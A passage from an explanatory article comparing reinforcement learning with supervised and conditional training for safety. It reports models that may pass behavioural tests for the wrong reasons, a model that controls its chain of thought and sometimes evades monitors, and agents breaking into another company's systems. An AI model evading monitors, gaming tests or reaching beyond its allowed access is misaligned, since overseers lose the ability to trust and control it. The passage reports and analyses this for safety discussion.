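The researchers warn against applying this finding to other companies' models. A commenter on *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* suggested that Google might be bad at reinforcement learning (RL) for safety, in which case better RL could have changed the scores. Another asked what the supervised data included. If earlier models trained with RL wrote some of it, RL would still have influenced the supervised versions. The tests also measure behaviour, so they may not detect a model that behaves well in tests for the wrong reasons, which was the original fear.

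That fear remains. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls the contents of its chain of thought better than the previous model did and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when asked to. These tests do not show that reinforcement learning caused either behavior.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, constant monitoring and alignment tests that a model must pass before wide internal use. It also changed how it grades its Astra model during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor. OpenAI was trying to make reinforcement learning safer, and nothing in its account suggests that it considered abandoning the method.

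### If labels had matched RLHF at conversation

One way to compare the explanations is to suppose that conditional training had equalled RLHF in chat quality, which is close to the truth, given the results of SteerLM and Chain of Hindsight. The table starts with the best-supported explanation.

| Explanation | Support | Would it still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Long, checkable tasks require a model to learn from its own attempts | Strong, but only for the period of reasoning models | Yes |
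| Fresh samples beat fixed data | Strong against fixed labels, weak against repeated labelling | Less so for chat |
| RLHF already worked and developers had built the tools | Good, though mostly from the order of events | Yes, since a tie is no reason to switch |
| New criteria require relabelling and retraining | Moderate, and limited to pretraining | Yes |
| The safety benefit was uncertain | Moderate | Yes, though accepting it would have cost less |
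| Filtering and DPO were simpler | Moderate for filtering, weak for DPO at the largest companies | Yes |
| The experiments were too small | Weak after 2023 | No |

Matching RLHF's chat quality would have removed only the least important obstacle to adopting conditional training. A developer who wanted a model to write software or prove theorems would still have needed to train it over many rounds of its own attempts. Adding labels to those attempts would have produced a method close to Quark, which its inventors already called reinforcement learning.
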